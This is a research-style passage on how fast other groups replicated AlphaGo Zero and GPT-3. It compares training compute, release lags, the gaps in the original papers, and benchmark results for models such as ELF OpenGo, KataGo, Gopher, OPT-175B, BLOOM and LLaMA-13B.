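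ELF OpenGo had a known weakness in ladders, long forced sequences in which one player chases a group of stones across the board. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but the network never fully mastered them. In games against the professionals, its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, but the professionals could not keep the advantage.

Tian and colleagues call their final ELF OpenGo model "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's smaller networks, which had 20 blocks of layers. They could not play against those networks because DeepMind had released no model. ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record is better than AlphaGo's 4–1 against Lee Sedol, and it used one GPU where that version of AlphaGo used 48 TPUs. Nobody showed that ELF OpenGo could match the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, whose network was twice as deep.

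| Breakthrough | Follower's result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo paper, January 2016 | Fine Art wins about 90% of games against champions, February 2017 | 12½ months |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | The same result by Fine Art | 11 months |
| AlphaGo paper, January 2016 | Anyone can download ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 27 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | PhoenixGo wins in Fuzhou, April 2018 | 6 months |
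| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Anyone can download ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 6½ months |

The two lags for AlphaGo Zero depend on the judgement that these programs were about as strong as its three-day version. If the target is the 40-day version, the lags are lower limits.

Releasing ELF OpenGo also helped other groups. Leela Zero's volunteers trained their networks partly on games that ELF OpenGo's networks had played, and later Leela Zero networks were considerably stronger than ELF OpenGo. In February 2019, Tian and colleagues listed four other open projects that aimed to reproduce AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, and five private ones, including Fine Art, Golaxy and DeepZenGo.

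### What the DeepMind papers left out

Tian gave missing details as one reason why AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were hard to reproduce, along with the computing cost and the complexity of the software. His team had to settle several points for itself:

- The constant c in the search formula. Neither paper gives it. The team chose 1.5 after early trials, and 1.5 did best of three values in a shortened training run.
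- The virtual loss. When several threads search at once, each temporarily counts the move it is examining as a loss, so that the others look elsewhere. Neither paper gives the size of this penalty. The team chose 1 and later tested six other values. A value of 0.5 did about as well, but with the remaining five the program won only 22% to 37% of its games against the version that used 1.
- The number of recent games that AlphaZero kept for training. The team used AlphaGo Zero's figure of 500,000.
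- The treatment of later moves. After the first 30 moves of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero always plays the move it has searched most. The papers do not make clear whether the network should learn to copy only that move or the whole spread of the search. The team chose the whole spread.
- The hardware that AlphaGo Zero used for self-play. Without it nobody could calculate what the original had cost.

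A poor choice on the first two points would have weakened the program badly, but the team made the natural guesses, which turned out well. The team discovered other problems only during training. At one stage the network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too early and the training games became too alike. The software then had to pick equal numbers of games won by each side. Some running averages inside the network also fell out of date and weakened its play until the team calculated them differently.

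The largest saving came from information that DeepMind did publish, though only after its October paper on AlphaGo Zero. Facebook first copied AlphaGo Zero's system, which paused for testing, and then switched to AlphaZero's, which produced self-play games more than five times as fast on the same hardware. In a 12-hour test with small networks, the AlphaZero method beat the AlphaGo Zero method 100–0.

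Tian and colleagues do not say how many weeks they lost to the gaps, but it cannot have been many, because the whole project took about four months from start to release. The team had changed the code while the prototype was training, so it could not reproduce its own model and had to train another from the beginning. Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019) announced this second model, which was about 150 Elo points stronger, in February 2019. A documented, repeatable match therefore took 16 months.

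### Training compute

AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to play games against itself and 64 more to train the network. After eight hours and 165,000 training steps, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, according to the December 2017 paper. At that pace, the full 700,000 steps would take about 34 hours, or 7,000 TPU-days. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) gives a total of 41 TPU-years, or about 15,000 TPU-days, based on a later version of the AlphaZero paper.

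Facebook used 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs for self-play and eight more for training. Tian and colleagues report nine days of training in one place and about 16 days of elapsed time for the run in another, which gives 18,000 or 32,000 GPU-days. Wu counts 13 to 14 days, or about 27,000 GPU-days, because the team took its final model from a point before the end of the run.

| Program | Chips for self-play | Time | Chip-days |
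|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours at the 2017 paper's pace, or 3 days by Wu's total | 7,000 to 15,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 9 to 16 days | 18,000 to 32,000 |
| KataGo | About 27 GPUs | 19 days | 513 |

TPU-days and GPU-days are not equivalent. Each of Facebook's GPUs played about one move a second, compared with 2.5 for each of DeepMind's self-play machines, and Pascutto estimated that one of DeepMind's chips was equivalent to about four high-end graphics cards. By these comparisons, AlphaZero's training took very roughly 18,000 to 60,000 GPU-days, and ELF OpenGo's figure is in the same range. Facebook matched the result by using about as much computing as DeepMind had, an amount which its paper describes as unattainable for most researchers.

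ELF OpenGo needed thousands of times as many chip-days as the image-recognition model AlexNet, and about as many as GPT-3 would have taken on Meta's faster chips. The groups that matched AlphaGo Zero quickly were therefore two large companies with spare chips and a volunteer project that borrowed chips.

### KataGo

David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, then showed that most of this computing was unnecessary. His program, KataGo, kept the general AlphaZero method and started from random play. It trained for 19 days on an average of 26 to 27 V100 GPUs, about 513 GPU-days in total. It won 60% to 64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo's final model.

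Wu claims a 50-fold saving in computation, and the arithmetic supports this. ELF OpenGo's total is 35 times KataGo's 513 GPU-days if one counts nine days of training, 62 times if one counts 16, and about 53 times by Wu's own count. He also compared the number and size of the network calculations in the programs' self-play games, which leaves out differences in hardware, and again found a factor of about 50.

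KataGo used less compute partly because it played fewer games, 4.2 million compared with ELF OpenGo's 20 million. Each game also took less compute. ELF OpenGo explored 1,600 continuations before every move, while KataGo explored an average of 225 in its first two days, which later rose towards 400. KataGo also began with a small network that took about a twenty-fourth as much compute to run as the final one, and it switched to the full size only after seven and a half days.

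Three of Wu's changes let KataGo learn as much from so much less play. The first deals with a conflict in AlphaZero's training. The network learns to judge positions from the results of games, and each game has only one result, so it benefits from many quick games. But it learns to choose moves from the search, which has to be deep to improve on the network's own choice. KataGo therefore searched deeply on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and trained the network's choice of moves only on the deep searches. In a two-day trial without this change, training took 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength.

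KataGo also learned to predict the final owner of each point on the board and the winning margin. Unlike a loss alone, final ownership shows which part of the board the network misjudged, so the network can correct its mistake sooner. Without these predictions, training took 1.65 times as long.

The last change was to the network's structure. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information only from neighbouring points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. Wu added layers that compute averages and maximums over the whole board and feed them back into the local calculations. Without these layers, training took 1.6 times as long.

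Some of the reduction in computation came from older work. Wu had the network predict the opponent's reply, as Tian and Zhu had done in Darkforest, which cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.3. He also restored some hand-designed inputs of the kind AlphaGo Zero had discarded, such as marks for stones that a ladder would capture. These inputs and a few small rules specific to Go gave a further reduction by a factor of 1.55.

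The measured factors multiply to about nine, well short of 50. Wu thinks the short trials understated them, since several of the changes helped more as training went on. He attributes some of the remaining difference to software and hardware, but he lacked the resources to check by rerunning ELF OpenGo on thousands of GPUs.

KataGo's code and trained models are public. Wu says several people have used the code to train a program from scratch to strong amateur level within days on a single GPU.

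## When did other large developers match GPT-3?

In the two years after OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, seven other companies or partnerships built nine language models on a comparable scale. The earliest was DeepMind's Gopher, which was finished in December 2020 and was better than GPT-3. Outsiders did not learn of any of the nine until May 2021, when the South Korean internet company Naver announced HyperCLOVA.

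### What OpenAI published

GPT-3's most striking ability was few-shot learning, or picking up a new task from worked examples, typically 10 to 100, without further training. Brown and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. The best earlier system that also answered without looking anything up scored 60.5%, even though it had been trained specifically to answer questions.

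Brown and colleagues published most of the method for building GPT-3. They reused the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, almost unchanged, and listed the number and width of the layers, the main training settings and each dataset's share of the training mix. They also trained seven smaller versions, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as training compute rose. Rivals could use that curve to estimate roughly how much a larger training budget would reduce the error.

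OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and training software private, so a rival needed a very large number of chips and its own software for splitting one model across them.

### The models that followed

In a study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it uses all its parameters on every input, learned by predicting the next piece of text, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's training compute. The definition does not include test scores, so a GPT-3-like model may perform worse than GPT-3.

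The table lists the nine GPT-3-like models that came out before Meta's OPT-175B, along with GPT-3 and PanGu-α, which does not meet the definition. "Produced" means when training ended. A training compute figure of "at least 1" is only the minimum that the definition requires. Many of the other figures are Cottier's estimates, and he warns on the front sheet of his database that the data are incomplete and the sources are not always the most reliable.

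| Model | Developer | Produced | Published | Training compute (10²³ FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, US | about October 2019 | May 2020 | 3.1 | – |
| Gopher | DeepMind, UK | December 2020 | December 2021 | 5.8 | Better |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | around the same time as Gopher | April 2021 | 0.5 | Very probably worse |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | between late 2020 and May 2021 | May 2021 | 0.5 to 7 | Unknown |
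| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | about June 2021 | August 2021 | at least 1 | Generally better at predicting text |
| LaMDA-PT | Google, US | by September 2021 | September 2021 | at least 1 | Probably worse |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, US | between mid-2021 and October 2021 | October 2021 | at least 1 | Apparently better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | by October 2021 | October 2021 | 3.5 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
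| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | by December 2021 | December 2021 | about 3 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, UK | by March 2022 | March 2022 | about 6 | Better |
| PaLM | Google, US | about November 2021 | April 2022 | at least 1 | Better |

The evidence is strongest for Gopher. Rae and colleagues compared it with the best published result from any language model on 124 tasks, and Gopher did better on 100 of them. It gained most where GPT-3 had been weak. On reading-comprehension questions from high-school exams, Gopher scored 71.6% and GPT-3 46.8%. Its gains in mathematics, logic and common sense were much smaller, and on several of those tasks it did worse than earlier models. DeepMind also used nearly twice as much compute to train Gopher as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

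Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, is almost exactly the same size as GPT-3. Rae and colleagues say it generally outperformed GPT-3 on tests of how well a model predicts text. It was the first documented match in English, going by public announcements alone, and came 14 or 15 months after the GPT-3 paper. Megatron-Turing NLG has three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but scored only 47.9% on the high-school exams, about one percentage point higher than GPT-3.

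It is hard to tell whether the Chinese and Korean models matched GPT-3, because their developers trained them mainly for languages other than English and did not compare them with GPT-3 on the same tests. Yuan 1.0 took about an eighth more training compute than GPT-3, from which Cottier infers that it was probably about as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English. Estimates of HyperCLOVA's training compute differ by a factor of more than ten. One database gives 5.4 × 10²² FLOP without a source, while Naver's own parameter and token counts imply about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Cottier puts the chance that HyperCLOVA was at least as capable as GPT-3 at 50%.

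Parameter count is a poor guide to which model first matched GPT-3. *PanGu-α* (2021) reports models of up to 200 billion parameters, more than GPT-3 has, built using 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend processors and 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text. But its developers trained the largest version on only about 40 billion tokens, less than a seventh of GPT-3's total, and Cottier is 90% confident that it was clearly less capable than GPT-3. Ranking models by parameter count and announcement date would wrongly record PanGu-α as the first match, at 11 months.

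### The delay before publication

After training a model, developers need time to test it and write the paper. Cottier estimates the delays at four months for GPT-3 and nine for Gopher, including about three months for this work.

He guesses, with little confidence, that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper was published. DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020 and published the paper 12 months later. The three-month allowance may be too short, since Meta took four months to publish OPT-175B after training it. Allowing four months would cut the two delays to three and eight months.

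Cottier has better evidence of why OpenAI delayed its paper than of why DeepMind did. An OpenAI staff member told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held back the GPT-3 paper partly because of worries about speeding up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly capable as people). The same person described the wait as tense, because a rival could have published first. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of DeepMind's Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had withheld the weights, data and code to limit the spread of things that could cause harm. Cottier had no direct explanation for the paper's delay, but he supposes the reason was the same.

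As a result, outsiders could badly misjudge the state of the field. In September 2021, 73 forecasters competing for prizes predicted, on average, that the best score on the MMLU exams would reach 57.1% by June 2022. Gopher, which scored 60.0%, had finished training nine months before the forecast.

If GPT-3 really did finish training in October 2019, OpenAI's lead over DeepMind was about 14 months, measured between the ends of the two training runs. Gopher finished training seven months after the GPT-3 paper appeared, but that gap may overstate how fast DeepMind reacted, because DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before the paper came out.

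### Who built them

Cottier is 85% confident that companies with more than $10 million in capital and machine-learning research among their main activities built every publicly known GPT-3-like model of the first two years, either alone or with a university, a state body or both.

These companies varied widely in size. Naver had assets of about $13 billion, while AI21 Labs had raised a reported $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1. State support mattered in China, where the government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory supplied computing power for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

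The finding depends somewhat on Cottier's compute threshold. The volunteer collective EleutherAI finished GPT-NeoX-20B in January 2022, using about 9.3 × 10²² FLOP to train it. That is 7% below his minimum, and he treats compute estimates as uncertain by a factor of two. A slightly lower threshold would have put an independent group on the list, but GPT-NeoX-20B was worse than GPT-3, so it would not have counted as a match. The finding also leaves out secret projects. Cottier knew of no intelligence agency that had built such a model but thought it plausible that one had.

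### Resources and conviction at DeepMind and Google

Cottier argues in the study for Rethink Priorities that DeepMind and Google already had the computing power, data and engineers for a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI published. He thinks they had not built one because they had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably scaling up would improve it.

There is good evidence that Google had the computing power. In January 2020 it presented Meena, a chatbot whose training took an estimated 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, more than a third of GPT-3's total. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI built GPT-3, though she was unsure whether they would have made it a priority. Microsoft must have had the chips too, because it provided the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

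Some researchers openly doubted that scaling would bring further gains. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, doubling model size between two recent systems had raised the score by only 1.5%. Brown and colleagues quote a 2020 paper that took this as a sign that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3, with ten times as many parameters as the larger of those systems, then beat the previous best score by eight points without worked examples and by 18 points with them. Even after the GPT-3 paper came out, participants in a workshop on the model found it remarkable that its abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

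But both companies had at least some of this conviction before May 2020. A commenter on the forum post *Are we in an AI overhang* noted that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, took only half a year to build T5, a model about eight times the size of GPT-2, and concluded that size was a key component of progress. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind's scaling work began soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier accepts that DeepMind's researchers may have understood the benefits of scaling about as well as OpenAI's did, and that OpenAI was more willing to bet on them. On this reading, DeepMind and Google were unwilling to commit so much computing power to a single model.

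Lack of conviction is a less likely explanation for the results of Google's first attempt at this scale, LaMDA-PT. The model has 137 billion parameters and meets Cottier's compute threshold, yet its average accuracy without worked examples appears to be lower than GPT-3's. Google did not surpass GPT-3 until it built PaLM, about 18 months after OpenAI's paper. This suggests Google still had things to learn about training such models after deciding to build one. Google may also have cared more about conversation than about GPT-3's tests, since it later adapted LaMDA-PT for dialogue.

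Large training runs also needed organisation. One participant in the GPT-3 workshop compared them to particle-accelerator experiments, because teams with different expertise have to run the tests, maintain the computers, develop the algorithms and keep checking the model for problems. DeepMind organised such a run within months of the GPT-3 paper, which supports Cottier's claim in DeepMind's case. Google's 18 months may reflect a late decision, a slow build or both. Cottier had almost no information about either company's internal plans.

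### How much GPT-3 sped up its rivals

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. He started by estimating when researchers would have expected a model like GPT-3 if OpenAI had not built it. He combined three estimates:

- The average trend. He used a chart of training compute from the research organisation Epoch and extended five different trend lines to GPT-3's level. They reached it between nine and 75 months after May 2020, and his weighted average was 25 months. He gave this estimate a weight of 30%.
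- The upper edge of the trend. Some language models had used about ten times as much compute as the trend line predicted for their date. He therefore looked for the date when the line would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was July 2020, two months after the paper. This estimate got 50%.
- One expert's opinion. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories towards large models about a year early. This got 20%.

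The combined figure is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

Cottier then lowered it to six. Turc had told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising, and leading developers had been taking more interest in large language models since about 2018. He widened the interval because he knew little about the two companies' plans.

Each step of the estimate is weak. The three starting figures differ by a factor of 12, so the result depends heavily on the weights. Equal weights would give 13 months. The cut from 11 months to six is a judgement. The compute trend describes the whole field, so it is weak evidence of what two particular companies were planning.

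Cottier also could not tell which part of GPT-3's release had the effect. OpenAI published the paper without its usual blog post, and Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their later peak until 11 July 2020. Searches peaked in the week of 19 July, after early API users had posted examples of the model writing working code. Irving did not say whether the push at DeepMind came from inside knowledge, the paper or this publicity.

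Cottier guesses that another group would have needed about six months to match GPT-3 if OpenAI had published nothing, but this is the same estimate, so it adds no independent support. If he is right, DeepMind would have finished a model like Gopher in about June 2021 without GPT-3. His interval allows any date from January 2021 to June 2022.

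## When could outsiders download a model as good as GPT-3?

The lag ranged from 23 months to more than 33, depending on who had to be able to download the model and which tests it had to pass. EleutherAI published open-weight models in the style of GPT-3 from 2021, but the largest had only about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. In May 2022 Meta offered researchers OPT-175B, a full-size replication of GPT-3. About two months later an international collaboration released BLOOM, which was almost exactly the same size, to everyone. Researchers disagreed about whether either model was as good as GPT-3. In February 2023 Meta followed with LLaMA-13B, a far smaller model that outscored GPT-3 on most of the tests Meta reported.

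| Model | Released | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Who could download it | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2021 | EleutherAI | 1.3 and 2.7 | Anyone | Similar in size to two of GPT-3's small versions |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | EleutherAI | 6 | Anyone | Similar in size to GPT-3's 6.7-billion version |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | EleutherAI | 20 | Anyone | Clearly worse than the full model |
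| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Meta | 175 | Researchers, on request | About level, with weak spots |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | BigScience | 176 | Anyone, with limits on use | Level on one set of tests, well behind on others |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | 130 | Applicants at first | Slightly better, by its developers' tests |
| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | Meta | 13 | Researchers | Better on most tests |

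### EleutherAI's models

Sid Black, who did the most to build EleutherAI's largest model, told Cottier that the group had aimed to replicate GPT-3 from the beginning. OpenAI had not released its training text, so EleutherAI assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of mostly English text that anyone could download.

*EleutherAI* (2022), the group's account of its own work, dates the first two models to 2021. GPT-Neo came in versions of 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J had six billion. Those sizes are close to those of three smaller versions of GPT-3. Within about a year of the GPT-3 paper, outsiders could download a rough counterpart to GPT-3's third-largest version, but the full GPT-3 was 29 times the size of GPT-J.

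Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) released the weights and training code of GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, under a permissive licence. They believed it was the largest model of its type with public weights. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, supplied the chips for free, and their group, EleutherAI, spent essentially no money of its own. Black and colleagues found that their model gained far more from five worked examples than GPT-3 versions of similar size did.

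GPT-NeoX-20B was still far behind the full GPT-3. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports MMLU exam scores of 33.6% for GPT-NeoX-20B and 43.9% for GPT-3. Random guessing on these four-option questions gives about 25%, so GPT-NeoX-20B had less than half of GPT-3's margin over chance.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

Cottier counts EleutherAI's project as a failed replication. A participant replied that the group could have continued, and that many members did not want to speed up the field.

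The group also appears to have been short of chips. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that it was "quite compute-constrained" and could not use as much computing for testing as for training. The team relied on its experience with smaller models, worked out the likely trade-offs from published research and asked people at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic for advice. Then it took its best guess and, in her words, "probably got a bit lucky".

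Skill seems to have been less of a problem. EleutherAI got 117 trillion operations a second out of each chip, about 80% of Meta's best speed with OPT-175B on the same type of chip. At EleutherAI's speed, a training run like GPT-3's would take about 31,000 chip-days, compared with about 9,000 for GPT-NeoX-20B, based on Cottier's estimate of its training compute. EleutherAI would therefore have had to borrow more than three times as many chip-days to train a model the size of GPT-3, not counting any testing.

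Both explanations can be true. A volunteer group has to persuade a sponsor to lend it more chips, and members who were uneasy about a larger open model had little reason to try. If the participant is right, the volunteers did not produce a model as good as GPT-3 partly because they chose not to, and the task was easier for them than it would seem from the lack of such a model.

### OPT-175B

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted OPT-175B to replicate GPT-3, so they left out methods for reducing toxic output. They described the model as comparable to GPT-3, with one-seventh of the carbon footprint.

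Training OPT-175B emitted an estimated 75 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 500 for GPT-3. This comparison exaggerates the saving in electricity, because Meta's power supply was also cleaner. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3 and 324 for OPT-175B. Meta therefore used about a quarter of the electricity, and each megawatt-hour produced about 40% less carbon dioxide. The 75 tons also leave out trial runs and downtime, which Zhang and colleagues thought would roughly double the total.

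The two training runs involved about the same amount of arithmetic, so most of the saving in electricity must have come from newer chips. Because Meta started later, it could use Nvidia's A100, the successor to the V100 that OpenAI had used.

Meta also published its logbook, a day-by-day record of the training run. Companies usually keep such records private. Summarizing the logbook, Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures over two months. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. The engineers removed more than 100 machines in total. From the difference between the number of machines removed and the number of manual restarts, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the system had also restarted itself at least 70 times.

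Training was also unstable. Sometimes the model's prediction error jumped and stayed high. The team usually went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The engineers also tried a simpler training algorithm, but it soon stopped making progress, and they then returned to the original. Partway through, they switched to a newer version of the training software, which made the run faster and more stable.

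These problems lengthened the run considerably. Touvron and colleagues, also at Meta, estimated from the logs that training took 34 days, compared with about 25 at Meta's best speed. The hardware failures occurred over two months. A group planning a replication from the GPT-3 paper alone could easily have allowed too little time, because Brown and colleagues did not report such interruptions.

OPT-175B's results are also less clear than the word "comparable" suggests. Zhang and colleagues write that their models performed similarly to GPT-3 on average when given worked examples, but in the caption to a chart of the same results they write that their models lag behind. They left two tasks out of the averages because each seemed to favour one of the two families of models. On one of these, a reading test, they could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when they queried GPT-3 through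 OpenAI's API. Their test set-up evidently differed from OpenAI's, so small gaps between the two models may not be meaningful.

OPT-175B's licence allowed only non-commercial use, and Meta did not always provide the access it had promised on request. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), who were building a rival model at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in *GLM-130B* that their applications had gone months without approval, so they had to copy OPT-175B's scores from Meta's paper instead of testing the model.

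### BLOOM

BLOOM came from BigScience, an open research project that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started with French language researchers. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds of them contributed directly. They divided into 30 working groups on matters such as data, design, testing and law. Stas Bekman, a Hugging Face engineer who appears to have led the model's development, told Cottier that the engineering group that ran the training probably had only about three people.

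The French state provided the computing power through a grant on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Le Scao and colleagues used 384 A100 chips for about three and a half months. Their run went more smoothly than Meta's. One or two chips failed in a typical week, but the team kept 32 spares that took over automatically. The prediction error jumped only once, and the model soon recovered.

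Training BLOOM used 433 megawatt-hours, a third more than OPT-175B and a third as much as GPT-3. Much of the difference from OPT-175B came from BLOOM's larger amount of training text, 366 billion tokens against 300 billion. The energy figures for BLOOM and OPT-175B count only the rated power of the chips. Touvron and colleagues added 10% for cooling and other overheads and got 475 megawatt-hours for BLOOM and 356 for OPT-175B, so BLOOM still used more.

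BLOOM was the first model of GPT-3's size that outsiders could download without asking permission. It was free and came out about 25 months after OpenAI's paper. Its licence forbids 13 kinds of use, and these limits also apply to models that people build from BLOOM, including by distillation.

BLOOM had a different purpose from GPT-3, though. Le Scao and colleagues wanted to serve people whom English-language models neglected, so they trained it on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. That left a smaller share for English, the language in which researchers mostly tested GPT-3.

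### GLM-130B

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up Zhipu.AI wanted an open model at least as good as GPT-3 in English that also worked in Chinese. Zhipu.AI paid for the team to use 768 A100 chips for 60 days. The team trained the model from 6 May to 3 July 2022 on 400 billion tokens, about half in each language. By the usual formula, the training compute was about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as GPT-3's.

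GLM-130B is an emulation. It learned to fill in gaps in a text, not only to predict the next token, and it can use the words on both sides of a gap. Zeng and colleagues also devoted 5% of the training to sets of tasks with written instructions. Before the final run, they had more than 30 failed attempts at this scale and spent months investigating why the training kept breaking down.

By its developers' measurements, GLM-130B scored 44.8% on MMLU, less than a point above GPT-3. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, it scored 80.2% compared with GPT-3's 76.2%. Its biggest lead was on 24 varied tasks from BIG-bench, where it scored 13.3 and GPT-3 scored 4.4 with no worked examples. With three examples, the scores were 15.1 and 13.2, so the lead was much smaller on few-shot learning, the ability GPT-3 was best known for.

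The team made the model easier to obtain and run. It chose 130 billion parameters so that the model would fit on one server with eight A100 chips. It then stored the weights at lower precision, which let the model run on four high-end gaming cards with almost no loss of accuracy. Tsinghua described the weights as publicly available when it announced the model in August 2022, but in mid-October Cottier found that people still had to fill in an application form much like Meta's.

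### Whether the large open models matched GPT-3

Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) offers the best independent comparison. It first listed the uses and qualities to evaluate, such as accuracy, robustness and fairness, and then chose tests to cover them. It ran many models through the same tests, which avoided comparing scores that laboratories had obtained in different ways.

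HELM gave each model five worked examples and used tasks in English. Le Scao and colleagues reproduce the results and describe BLOOM as roughly level in accuracy with the first public version of GPT-3 and behind OPT-175B. OPT-175B was therefore at least about level with that version of GPT-3. BLOOM and OPT-175B both trailed the version that OpenAI had since trained to follow instructions.

BLOOM did much worse on other tests. Zeng and colleagues ran it on MMLU with the same prompts they used for their own model, GLM-130B, and BLOOM scored about 32%, 12.7 points lower than GLM-130B. On LAMBADA, their figures show OPT-175B one or two points below GPT-3 and BLOOM about eight points below. Zeng and colleagues were promoting a competing model, but BLOOM's gap of nearly 12 points to GPT-3 on MMLU is too large for the choice of prompts alone to explain.

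Jingfeng Yang argued that none of the public attempts had worked. In a blog post of February 2023, *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023), he defined failure as not reaching the performance in the GPT-3 paper with a model of similar or greater size. By that standard, he judged that Google's PaLM had succeeded and that OPT-175B and BLOOM had failed. He found GLM-130B's claims "questionable" beyond the tasks its developers had chosen. Yang proposed several causes:

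- Filtering. OpenAI and Google trained a program to pick out low-quality web pages and removed them. Meta and BigScience did not.
- Repetition. Meta removed duplicate documents, but many remained in the parts of its data that came from the Pile.
- Variety. BLOOM's training text contained many academic datasets and less general web text than GPT-3's.
- Number format. Meta stored numbers in a 16-bit format that can only represent a limited range, so large values could overflow and disrupt training. BigScience switched to a format with a wider range.
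- Repairs. Meta changed settings repeatedly during the run. BigScience added an extra layer to keep training stable, which made the model worse at tasks without examples.

The last point about BLOOM is well supported, because Le Scao and colleagues measured the harm from the extra layer themselves. They kept the layer as a precaution, though they noted that the new number format may have made it unnecessary. The other causes are plausible, but nobody had the chips to test them by retraining a model of this size with one thing changed. OpenAI had also not described its data preparation in enough detail for anyone to copy it.

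Yang suggests that training on more tokens may have helped GPT-3, but this does not fit his own figures. GPT-3 and OPT-175B both processed 300 billion tokens, and BLOOM processed 366 billion. GPT-3 did draw on a larger collection of text, about 500 billion tokens compared with 180 billion for Meta's OPT-175B. OPT-175B therefore went through its text more than one and a half times on average, which may have taught it less.

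Yang also relied partly on comparisons with OpenAI's later models, which many users found much better than any open model. These comparisons are evidence of how far open models trailed OpenAI's then-current ones, but they don't show that open models were worse than the original GPT-3 of May 2020.

These results suggest that OPT-175B roughly matched the original GPT-3 in English, with some weak spots. BLOOM probably fell short, although it came close on HELM. GLM-130B probably matched GPT-3, but almost all the evidence comes from its developers.

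### LLaMA-13B

Meta's next attempt was a model with only 13 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues trained it on one trillion tokens, all from public sources and more than three times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. By the usual formula, training it took about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's training compute.

DeepMind had shown in March 2022, with its model Chinchilla, why a small model could do so well. Its researchers fitted a formula to the results of many training runs:

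loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28.

The loss is the model's average prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, the parameter term is 0.06, the token term is 0.25 and the total loss is 2.00. GPT-3 was very large for the amount of text it was trained on, and more text would have reduced its loss far more than more parameters.

Cottier used the formula to find the model that would match GPT-3's loss with the least training compute. That model has about 15 billion parameters, trains on 1.17 trillion tokens, and takes a third of GPT-3's training compute. Its parameter term is 0.14 and its data term is 0.17. LLaMA-13B has similar parameter and token counts, and the formula gives it a loss of 2.02, slightly worse than GPT-3's.

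It scored better on most tests. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the 11 tests for which Touvron and colleagues report question-answering scores for both models.

| Test | GPT-3 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 60.5 | 78.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical problems) | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 70.2 | 73.0 |
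| ARC, easy (school science) | 68.8 | 74.8 |
| ARC, challenge (harder school science) | 51.4 | 52.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | 56.4 |
| RACE, middle school (reading) | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| RACE, high school (reading) | 45.5 | 47.2 |
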